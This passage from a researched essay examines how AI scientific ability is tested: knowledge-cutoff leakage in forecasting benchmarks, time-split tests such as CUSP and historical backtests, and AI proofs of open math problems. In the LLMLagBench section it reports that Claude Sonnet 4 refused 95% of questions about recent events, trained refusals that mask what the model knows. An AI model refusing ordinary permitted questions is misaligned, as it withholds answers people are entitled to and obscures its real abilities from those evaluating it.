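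They did find a leak in one of the four models, GPT-5.5, using a cleaner comparison. ForecastBench, the forecasting benchmark that supplied the questions, keeps forecasts that earlier OpenAI models made before the outcomes were known, so those forecasts can't contain leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage over them fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). At dates that were not cutoffs, the largest jump was 0.048. This is fairly good evidence of a leak, though only 60 of the 399 questions resolved before the cutoff.

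The method also worked on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems on which earlier researchers had documented leakage. GPT-4o's success rate fell at its cutoff by 9.0 percentage points more than the control models' did, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points more.

### Which date is the cutoff?

The first estimator depends on knowing the cutoff, and sources disagree even about stated dates. Zhang and Stadie use December 2025 for GPT-5.5, while *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) lists late 2024. December 2025 seems more likely, since the earlier GPT-5.4 has a stated cutoff of August 2025. Zhang and Stadie also found that moving the assumed date 30 or 60 days later shrank the jump by about as much as a December cutoff would predict. Moving it 60 days earlier gave a result that didn't fit, but only 18 questions had resolved by then.

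Some models have two cutoff dates, one for their training data and an earlier one for reliable knowledge. Anthropic states that it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on text through July 2025, but that the model's knowledge is most reliable through January 2025. *FinCutBench* (2026) measured the boundary of Claude Haiku 4.5's financial knowledge at February 2025, which matches the model's stated date for reliable knowledge, although its training data run to July 2025.

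For a leakage test, the later date matters more. The model probably knows some, but not most, of the outcomes from between the two dates. A tester who treats questions from those months as clean may include leaked ones, and one who looks for a jump at either date may find a gradual change instead.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the answers suddenly got worse:

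| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Answers got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops may have gone through separate training stages. But models from nine companies got worse in the same month, February 2023, so a change in the questions, or in web text that all the companies used, seems a likelier explanation. The measured dates can also be too early, because developers train some models to refuse questions about recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions after its second drop, and a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the answer.

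In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) explain why a model's knowledge can be older than its stated cutoff. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and found which month's versions each model predicted best. They call this month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The RedPajama model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019, even though its training text included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

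Cheng and colleagues found two causes. New collections of web pages contain many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences, such as spacing or citation numbers. As a result, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training text were versions from before 2023. The researchers could check this because the training text is public. They also tried their method on closed models but couldn't verify the results, according to Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025).

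An early effective cutoff doesn't protect a test from leakage. RedPajama fitted the 2019 versions better, but its training text still contained the 2023 pages. A stated cutoff can also be too early. *Re-Search* (2026) cites an audit that puts the effective cutoff of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at July 2025. DeepSeek's summary of its training data gives a date two months earlier, but the summary covers only part of the data.

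### Measuring leakage claim by claim

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, by Zhang, Stadie and Ryan Chen, weighs each claim in a model's reasoning by how much it affects the forecast. The researchers measure this effect by rerunning the model with different combinations of claims.

Suppose the forecast is 50% with no claims, 60% with only claim A, 80% with only claim B, and 85% with both. Claim A adds 10 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, an average of 7.5. Claim B adds 30 or 25, an average of 27.5. These averages are called Shapley values, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised them to divide the gains of a group among its members. If only B became public after the as-of date, the leaked share of the reasoning is 27.5 / 35, or 79%. In general:

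leaked share = sum of |Shapley value| over leaked claims / sum of |Shapley value| over all claims

Fifteen claims can be combined in 32,768 ways, so the researchers estimate the values from a sample. When the models had no search tool and the questions resolved after every model's cutoff, the measured share was 0.2–0.6%, so the method rarely reports leaks that don't exist. On questions from before the cutoffs, the share was five to nine times higher.

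A tester cannot correct a score by subtracting the leaked share from it. In one experiment, a model estimated the salaries in 137 basketball contracts. With only an instruction about the date, 58.5% of its reasoning was leaked and its accuracy was 0.635. With the claim-checking system TimeSPEC, the leaked share fell to 12.8% and accuracy rose to 0.695. On Supreme Court cases, a date-limited search raised the leaked share from 11.7% to 32.5%, but accuracy rose only from 0.815 to 0.835.

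The measure would also work badly on a derivation, where every step is necessary. In a derivation with ten steps, each step would get the same Shapley value. If the one leaked step was the idea that space is curved, the derivation would count as only 10% leaked.

### A single discovery

The two estimators need many dated questions with scores. Even with 399 questions, the evidence on GPT-5.5 depended on the 60 that resolved before its cutoff. A test on general relativity has only one question, usually scored pass or fail.

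It also offers no useful cutoff. For a modern model, the discovery lies more than a century before the cutoff, and a jump in 2025 would be little evidence of what the model learned about 1915. For a history-limited model with a cutoff of 1911, the discovery comes after the cutoff, where the estimator assumes no leakage. But such a model's leaks come from misdated books and later introductions to old ones, which may date from any year and need not produce a jump at the cutoff.

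If the audited model passes and a clean control fails, the cause could be leakage, greater ability or luck, and one result isn't enough to tell which.

A tester also cannot subtract the average inflation measured on other questions. In the experiment with planted articles, the same number of leaked articles helped 13 times as much on the hardest questions as on the easiest. General relativity surprised most physicists, and later writers have described it in great detail, so it is the kind of case where Zhang and Stadie's formula predicts the most leakage.

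## What do time-split tests over many recent discoveries show?

A test on general relativity gives only one result, which leakage, luck or a generous judge could explain. Researchers have therefore built time-split tests from hundreds or thousands of recent findings. They split the scientific literature at a cutoff date, give the system the earlier part and score its output against the later part. Models often recognize a plausible next step but are much worse at predicting which step scientists will take.

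### Fish oil and thermoelectric materials

By the mid-1980s, some medical papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others had reported that patients with Raynaud's disease, a circulation problem in the fingers, have unusually viscous blood. No paper connected the two findings until 1986, when the information scientist Don Swanson did so and proposed fish oil as a treatment. A small clinical trial later gave the idea some support. Swanson's work started literature-based discovery, which relies on the idea that if one set of papers links A to B and another links B to C, then A may be linked to C, even if nobody has noticed.

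Vahe Tshitoyan and co-authors ran a statistical version of this test in 2019 to look for thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. They trained a small model on materials-science abstracts to represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts had similar vectors. They then ranked the materials not yet studied as thermoelectrics by how close their vectors were to that of "thermoelectric". When they used only abstracts published before a past cutoff date, the top 50 materials were about eight times as likely as random unstudied ones to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years.

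Their model was history-limited, so it could not have memorized the answers. But a material that was later studied does not necessarily work well. The method can also rank only materials that the old abstracts mention, so it can't score a newly invented one. *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses a similar test with a prediction date of 2001 and has to leave out materials that first appeared later.

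### CUSP

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, introduced a much broader test called CUSP. It covers 4,760 results from January 2024 to March 2026, taken from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell*, lists of popular AI papers and AI leaderboards. GPT-4o turned these into up to four kinds of question:

- whether an advance will happen by a given date, asked about both the real claim and an altered one
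- which of four approaches will achieve it
- how the model would solve the problem itself
- when the result will become public

A December 2025 paper reported a new kind of compound that strengthened pain relief from the opioids morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing fentanyl's side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted that this discovery would not happen by then, chose one of the wrong approaches and estimated that the discovery would come in November 2029.

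On results from after its cutoff in August 2025, GPT-5.4 chose the right approach 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right about whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time. When it had to propose its own approach, it scored 3.3 out of 10 for matching the one scientists actually took. (The paper's methods section defines this score differently, as whether the proposal addresses the stated problem.)

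Models are probably better at choosing answers than at proposing them. Scale Labs also found that they do better on multiple-choice questions than on open versions of the same questions. Its benchmark, described in *SciPredict AI Research Scientist*, tests how well models predict the results of experiments published after March 2025. The best listed model, Gemini 3 Pro, had an accuracy of about 25%.

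The 49.1% is harder to interpret. The models' scores give real and altered claims equal weight, so always answering "no" would score 50%. Wu and colleagues say that always answering "no" would do better than the models, at 57%, but that figure is the share of altered claims among all the questions, without the equal weighting.

The questions may also be faulty. Even with an unrestricted web search, which could find the published paper, GPT-5.4 answered only 59.9% of them correctly in a sample of 500 results. One paper reported that interactions between metal atoms dominate in certain catalysts. The altered version of this claim added that it holds for particles smaller than 2 nanometres. CUSP counts "no" as the right answer because the abstract doesn't mention that size, but the altered claim could still be true.

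### CUSP with and without web search

Wu and colleagues used the same 500 results to compare the model alone, a search limited to material from before its cutoff, and an open search. GPT-5.4's scores were:

| Question | Results before the cutoff: no search | Limited search | Open search | Results after the cutoff: no search | Limited search | Open search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 49% | 62% | 61% | 53% | 49% | 55% |
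| Which approach? | 85% | 94% | 97% | 82% | 77% | 92% |
| Own proposal, out of 10 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| When? (1 = exact month) | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that more knowledge from before the cutoff improves forecasts. For GPT-5.4, nearly all of the improvement is on results from before the cutoff. The search seems to be limited to papers from before the model's own cutoff, so for those results it could return the very paper that the question was about. On later results, the limited search slightly improved GPT-5.4's proposals and did not significantly improve anything else. With the search, DeepSeek R1 did better on later results at both choosing approaches and predicting dates.

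They also found that all six models tended to predict dates that were too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. Some of this is survivorship bias, because the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, about seven months after GPT-5.4's cutoff. A forecaster who reasonably expected each advance sometime in the next five years would look much too pessimistic on the ones that came early. But there is a little evidence of real pessimism. In April 2026, the best score on a test of AI agents using computers was 79.6%. It reached 83% one month later, sooner than any of the models predicted.

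Wu and colleagues compared people with GPT-4o on 100 AI results. Given the same background material, people chose the right approach 67% of the time and GPT-4o 40%. People were also better at predicting whether an advance would happen, with 73% accuracy against 52.5%. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the people answered after many of the results had come out. The researchers told them to skip any result they recognized, but this works only if people notice what they remember.

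### Newer models on unseen papers

Nobody seems to have published CUSP scores for a model newer than GPT-5.4. The closest evidence is *A Benchmark for Scientific Reasoning*, a talk by the MIT researcher Manso (2026) about a test of GPT-5.5 on 260 papers that appeared after its cutoff. Software removed papers whose results can't be reached by reasoning alone. From each remaining paper, it extracted a question and the minimum assumptions needed to make it precise. For example, one paper adds a term of unknown strength to Einstein's theory of gravity, and the question was how strong the term could be.

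GPT-5.5 fully solved about 47% of the papers in quantum physics and 22% in general relativity. Across all seven fields, it fully solved about five times as many as OpenAI's o3, a model from about a year earlier. An attempt took around 20 minutes and cost roughly $5.

These results are much better than CUSP's, but the task is different. The question and its assumptions came from the finished paper, so GPT-5.5 did not have to guess what physicists would do next, decide that the extra term was worth studying, or work out which assumptions would lead to an answer.

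Scores on new papers also don't show how much a model relied on memory for old ones. In CUSP, GPT-5.4 chose the right approach only 3.8 percentage points less often on papers from after its cutoff than on earlier ones. In *InquiTree* (2026), a test of the steps in a research project, every model except DeepSeek-R1 did clearly worse on papers from after its cutoff. As the work on forecasting showed, the age or difficulty of the questions can produce either pattern.

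### Mao's historical backtest

Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, tests whether a system can pose good questions, the ability that Wolf and Hassabis care about most. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a cutoff date, preferably at least four years ago. Mao used the end of 2020.
2. Generate questions using only papers from before the cutoff, and record which papers each question is based on.
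3. Freeze the questions before looking at any later literature.
4. Collect later papers by fixed rules and store them separately. Mao's are from 2021 to 2026.
5. For each question, retrieve the eight later papers whose titles and abstracts are most similar to it.
6. Have a judge read them and decide what happened to the question (answered, partly addressed, posed by others but still open, or ignored) and to its premise, the claim it rests on.

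After the freeze, nobody may edit a question, and a changed version belongs in a new test. Otherwise testers could gradually reword the questions to fit what they know happened. The rule can't prevent hindsight before the freeze, as Mao's best example shows. For a system studying the atmospheres of distant planets, the frozen question was whether the very low amount of water reported on the planet HD 209458 b was real or an artifact of the analysis. Three later studies found that it was an artifact. But the system's original question had taken the low figure for granted. Someone who knew the later literature reworded it before the freeze, and Mao acknowledges that the original version could not have led to this result.

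The larger comparison relies less on editing. Mao had several methods generate questions about the same field and used GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Method | Questions | At least partly addressed or posed by others | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a template from random papers | 125 | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| Ask GPT-4.1 for the most valuable open questions | 125 | 96% | 15% | 0% |
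| Ask whether highly cited results hold | 125 | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| Find contradictions and fill in a template | 125 | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Find contradictions and have GPT-4.1 word the questions | 125 | 74% | 39% | 13% |

In the last two methods, a simple program looks for pairs of abstracts that disagree, such as when one reports water on a planet and the other finds none. Either GPT-4.1 or a template then only has to turn the disagreement into a question. Mao concludes that the structure of the evidence is a better source of questions than a language model's general sense of the field.

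That may be true, but the comparison favours contradictions. If two papers disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so later work has a good chance of refuting a premise. Only 5% of the questions from direct prompting named a particular planet or other object, compared with 95% of those GPT-4.1 wrote from contradictions. Prompting for specific, testable questions might have closed much of the gap. Mao also says one prompt and one family of models can't show what language models can do in general.

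Scientists answered 11% of even the random questions, which serve as a control, and direct prompting was not significantly better at 15%. The larger sample also changed two conclusions that Mao had drawn from ten questions per method. With 125 questions, simply asking whether famous results hold found four premises that later turned out to be false, which only the original system had seemed able to do in the smaller sample.

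Mao also moved the cutoff to 2010, 2015 and 2024. With direct prompting, the share answered was 14.7% for the three earlier cutoffs and 16.0% for the last, which tested a period after GPT-4.1's training data ended. If direct prompting had depended on remembered answers, it should have done worse on that period.

The similarity between GPT-4.1's questions and later papers is weaker evidence of memorization, although Mao considers it a possible sign. The questions had an average similarity score of 0.722, but questions made from contradictions without a language model scored 0.721.

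### How well do graders agree?

These percentages depend on the judge, so Mao had two human graders and five models label the same 90 questions. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because two graders who both call most questions "partly addressed" will often agree even without reading them. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each grader uses each label. If two graders agree on 42% of questions and would agree on 30% by chance, κ is (0.42 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.17.

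The two human graders agreed little on what had happened to the questions (κ = 0.17). Two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions (κ = 0.60), but neither model had a κ above 0.21 with either human. If Mao had checked the judge only by comparing models, as testers often do, the labels would have seemed far more reliable than they are. The models may agree with each other because they were trained on similar text and share the same habits.

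Mao blames the labels, since even careful readers disagree about when a paper has "substantially" answered a question. The choice of graders probably contributed too. One was a professional annotation team and the other was a non-expert who had helped build one of the tested systems, and two astronomers might have agreed more often.

The 39% in the table is therefore best read as GPT-4.1's judgment. The ranking is more reliable, because all three judges Mao tried rated more questions as answered when they came from contradictions worded by GPT-4.1 than when they came from direct prompting. The judge can also tell relevant papers from irrelevant ones to some extent. When Mao gave it papers retrieved for a different question, the share of questions it rated as at least partly addressed or posed by others fell from 74% to 20%, though ideally it would have fallen to zero.

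### Questions frozen until 2031

Mao has also started a prospective test. On 17 August 2026, four of the methods each produced 50 questions from 9,133 papers, and Mao published a digital fingerprint of the files, which would reveal any later change to them. The scoring will use papers from 2027 to 2030 and can't begin before 2031. The four-and-a-half-month gap before the scoring period is meant to exclude papers already on their way to publication.

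As in any prospective test, a good score can't come from memory. But the questions are public, so astronomers may read them and decide to answer some. The test also covers only four methods from 2026, which will be very old by the time the results arrive.

### Drug targets and the newest database

Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* how a current database can reveal the answer. They asked six open models which drug targets would enter their first clinical trial for a given disease in the following year, for each year from 2021 to 2026. A drug target is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug acts on. Each correct target appeared alongside ten others that researchers had already tried against related diseases.

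The score is the probability that a model ranks a correct target above an incorrect one, so guessing gets 0.5. Simply counting each target's past trials in the same area of medicine gets 0.754. The models could also use a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about genes, drugs and diseases, either as it stood before the year in question or in its newest version. For trials after the models' cutoffs, three of them scored:

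| Model | No graph | Graph from before the trial | Newest graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.741 | 0.749 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.942 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 0.719 | 0.728 | 0.943 |

For most of the correct targets, the facts supplied by the newest graph included the trial that the model was supposed to predict. This may explain why mediocre forecasters seem to become excellent with that graph. With the earlier graph, no model improved significantly after its cutoff, and the models' forecasts were about as good as those made by counting past trials.

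An earlier version of the study leaked hindsight through its choice of wrong answers. The rule for choosing them excluded any target that later entered a trial for another disease, although nobody could have known at the time which targets would. This made the questions for earlier years easier, so performance seemed to decline over time, even for a ranking that used no model. Siu and colleagues corrected the rule after reviewers commented.

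Their models had at most 70 billion parameters and answered yes or no without written reasoning. A stronger reasoning model might make better use of the earlier graph.

### Hakken

*Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sony AI system that predicts new relationships between biomedical concepts, such as a drug preventing a disease. The team trained it on relationships published by 2020 and tested it on later ones. It predicted 66.5% of the later relationships (its recall), while an earlier version without a language model predicted 71.7%. But when rare kinds of relationship counted as much as common ones, adding the language model raised recall from 46.1% to 60.7%.

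That gain is hard to interpret because the language model, a version of Mistral 7B, was released in May 2024 and so has probably seen biomedical text from after 2020. Besold and colleagues can't fully exclude leakage but consider it very unlikely, which seems too confident.

They also ran backtests with cutoffs of 1990, 2000 and 2010. Recall fell by only about 8% over the following ten years, and the pattern was almost the same for each cutoff. They infer that many discoveries can be predicted from the literature well in advance. Leakage could produce a similar pattern, because a language model that has read about discoveries from both 1991 and 1999 could predict them about equally well.

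Besold and colleagues stress recall because precision, the share of predictions that are right, is hard to measure. An unconfirmed prediction may still turn out to be true. But a system can raise its recall just by making more predictions. In their comparison, a simple rule-based method had a recall of 91%, but only 29% of its predictions matched later findings.

Laboratory experiments can test predictions that no paper has confirmed. Hakken produced about 1.5 million hypotheses related to ageing, and biologists chose three to test. Experiments supported two: that the gene TP53 affects the activity of the gene BAMBI, and that the protein RAF1 affects the activity of the gene TNF. These results are encouraging, but three is a very small sample, and TP53 is known to influence many genes. To show how much Hakken contributed, the biologists would also have to test similar pairs that it considered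 unlikely.

### Agreement with what science did

All the time-split scores depend on what scientists happened to do. Nobody could address one question in Mao's first set, about the planets of the star TRAPPIST-1, until the James Webb Space Telescope had observed them. If the telescope's launch had slipped by five years, the judge would have labelled the question "ignored". A test can also reward a system for predicting a result that later turns out to be wrong. With a cutoff of 2016, it would have rewarded predicting the low water figure for HD 209458 b that appeared in 2017.

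Vague predictions have an advantage because more papers can match them. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the recent papers on a machine-learning topic and asked for five ideas that researchers would soon pursue. With one way of summarizing the papers, at least one idea from the small model Qwen2.5-7B matched a later paper 94.9% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the stronger GPT-4.1. Qwen's ideas were also rated broader in a separate check that didn't use the later papers. Li and colleagues don't know how much of Qwen's lead this breadth explains.

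Specific proposals have the opposite problem, because a valid approach that nobody tried counts as a miss. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg formulated quantum mechanics with arrays of numbers, and a few months later Erwin Schrödinger formulated an equivalent version with waves. If Schrödinger had worked on something else, a system that proposed his version would have scored badly on a test that compared its theory with the one physicists developed, even though it was right.

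This matters more when developers use agreement as a training reward. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) train a system to write research proposals, partly by rewarding it for making the same choices and citing the same work as a human paper on the same problem. They acknowledge that such problems have many plausible solutions. Their training can therefore teach the system to discard a good idea because it isn't in the one paper used for comparison.

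It also weakens the time split. The system can search only papers from before 2026, but its 14,500 training examples and the 277 papers used to test it all come from 2026. Liu and colleagues divided that year's papers between training and testing at random, so training may have taught the system which ideas were popular that year.

Before giving credit for an approach nobody took, a tester has to check whether it works. Manso's judge can do this for a derivation because it accepts any valid path to the required result. To check a proposal for the painkiller question in CUSP, someone would have to make the compound and test it on animals.

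## Can unsolved problems or invented worlds replace the historical test?

A tester can avoid known answers by giving a system a problem nobody has solved, or by building an artificial world whose laws aren't in any book. Unsolved problems now give much better evidence that AI can find something new than any historical test does. But neither approach tests whether a system could have produced general relativity. Someone has to pose an open problem before a system can solve it, and an invented world contains only the laws its designer put in.

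### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In 2008 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture about how much advantage quantum computers can have on random data. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input's bits. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies noticeably between inputs, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it, however many bits there are. A bit's influence is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs.

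PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. An ordinary computer estimating f should therefore read x₄ first. If there is always an influential bit to read next, the ordinary computer can imitate the quantum computer on most inputs without needing exponentially more reads. The theorem covers only yes-or-no questions. It limits how often a computer reads its input, not its total computing time (Swayne, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, 2026).

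The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its research system with copies of a non-public Anthropic model in autumn 2026, and the system had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The system later improved the result twice while working on related problems.

People chose the problem and built the research system, or harness, around the model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he does not know how much the harness contributed compared with the model. The proof also draws on published ideas by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others, and a Stanford group had settled a special case in August. The system proved the conjecture before the field did, but Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved it themselves with some more years.

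### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The school method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it repeatedly to larger matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Over the following decades, other researchers lowered it to about 2.37. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2.

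In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, and on 24 November it published a proof that no method can do better. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, n^(9/4) is about 5.6 million, while n³ is a billion.

Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the second result. He had never expected a proof that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than a proof that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. He had often heard colleagues say with great confidence that the exponent was 2, so a model that repeated the consensus would have given the wrong answer. The result counts against Shalyt and colleagues' worry that training pushes models towards a field's consensus, at least where the model can prove the consensus wrong.

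### How much did people direct the work?

The October method was one of 372 results that OpenAI released together. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. In May, OpenAI's model had refuted Paul Erdős's conjecture about points in a plane in response to what Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* calls "a straightforward query to a chatbot".

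That conjecture concerned how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. The best arrangement previously known, a square grid, gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős believed that the number of pairs could not keep growing as fast as n raised to a fixed power above 1. The model found arrangements in which it does grow that fast.

A single prompt can still help a lot, for example by naming a promising technique or specifying whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the 372 results. Outsiders therefore can't check the rest for this kind of help. Less is known about the prompting behind the November proof.

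The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September took far more computing power than the average October result. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and it carries a million-dollar prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. The company began this work after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A team that hears such a rumour learns before spending millions that success may be possible with current models, whereas an astronomer looking for Vulcan had no such encouragement.

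### What a proof leaves open about physics

These results show that AI can do more than repeat what it has read. No model could have learned from earlier text that the exponent is 9/4, and checking proofs in Lean leaves almost no room for lenient grading. The results also come from the strongest systems, while the historical test works best with models that are too weak to tell us much about those systems.

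But each system was trying to settle a statement that people had already written down. In 1911 nobody could have given a system an equivalent statement about gravity. A program could have checked whether a proposed theory agreed with Newton's law for weak gravity and gave the right drift for Mercury's orbit, but a wrong theory with an adjustable constant could pass both checks. No program can check whether nature follows a theory. Einstein's prediction for the bending of starlight could not be tested until the eclipse of 1919.

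A physicist also has to decide which observations to trust, as Einstein did when he kept his theory despite Kaufmann's measurements. Proving a mathematical conjecture doesn't require this judgment, because the proof starts from definitions rather than from measurements that could be wrong.

The proofs may still contain inventions that would matter in physics. One October result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In messages that Aaronson (2026) published in *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, told her husband that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Her first impression was that the paper was nearly impossible to read without AI help. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes a more familiar kind of advance,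 in which the AI's proof starts where his own paper stopped and gets further with tricks that specialists in neighbouring subjects probably knew collectively.

If Moshkovitz is right, AI has come closer to the kind of creativity that Gangloff illustrates with Galois, who invented a new kind of object to settle a question. But the system invented its code to prove a conjecture that people posed in 2002.

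### Answers that are already in print

An "open" problem may already have a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had in fact found existing solutions, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, had marked them as open because he did not know of any solution. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is a different ability from solving the problems.

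A case in biology is harder to classify. In February 2025 Google announced that its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, had reproduced an unpublished finding by José Penadés's group at Imperial College London. The group had asked how certain pieces of DNA that move between bacteria can turn up in many species. These pieces build their own protein shells but need tails from viruses to enter a bacterium. The group had found that the pieces can enter different species because they use tails from different viruses. The co-scientist ranked this explanation first after two days, while the group had spent years reaching it. This seems to be the intermediate case that Benrimoh and colleagues mention.

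*New Scientist* reported the following month that the group had published a paper in 2023 describing how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and that the system had received it. The remaining step was to infer that the tails could come from viruses of other species. Penadés said that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together. Combining them is a real achievement, much like Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, but a smaller one than finding the whole mechanism without help.

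Unpublished work can leak too. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on questions close to the Navier–Stokes problem and had used OpenAI's products. According to Axios, OpenAI said it had not looked at their data while working on the proof. It could not rule out that anonymized data derived from their use had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appeared different.

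Famous open problems make better tests than obscure ones, even though fame makes leakage more likely in a historical test. Hundreds of specialists would have noticed a published solution to an open problem in matrix multiplication, but an obscure question from a 1970s conference may have an answer that nobody remembers.

### Counting the failures

Google DeepMind's early 2026 study of the Erdős problems shows how much a list of successes can leave out. Its researchers ran an AI system on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Experts graded 200 of the candidate solutions and found 137 wrong and another 50 correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős could not have intended. For eight of the remaining 13, the literature already contained a solution, so the study produced five apparently new ones, or 0.7% of the problems attempted.

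The 50 solutions to the wrong problem also show a limit of automatic checking. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the problem mathematicians intended.

Later reports vary in how much they reveal about failures:

| Attempt | Problems tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, early 2026 | 700 | 5 apparently new solutions |
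| First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | More than half solved |
| First Proof, June 2026 | 10 | Best model solved 6 or 7 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Number not announced | 10 solved |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 results, about 63% of them full solutions |

OpenAI said in August that its ten solutions had cost less than $2,000 each, but as Willison (2026) noted, it did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. The October release is much better in this respect. Its 372 results are 9.3% of the problems tried, and the full solutions alone are about 5.9%. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, according to Leech and colleagues. These rates can't be compared directly with DeepMind's, because DeepMind used a different list of problems and the October list consisted of major ones.

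The failures matter for judging how often a system succeeds and on what kinds of problem. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from the October release, because he assumed OpenAI had tried it. If OpenAI had, a result that looks from outside like steady progress depended partly on which company happened to succeed.

First Proof avoids most of this by fixing the list of problems beforehand. Mathematicians set ten research questions whose answers they had found but not yet published, and gave AI developers a week to solve them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the mathematicians chose questions unlikely to be in the models' training data. The answers are known, as in a historical test, but only to a few people. Even so, for some problems OpenAI had people choose the best of several attempts to submit, and it said its process was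 less clean than a controlled evaluation should be.

Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model in the second round solved six or seven of the ten problems. Six successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Writing more problems is slow because each one uses up a mathematician's unpublished result.

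An open problem can also serve as a test only once, because the published proof becomes part of the training data for later models. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on the system that passed it either, because OpenAI has not given them access, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) points out.

### ARIA's worlds with hidden rules

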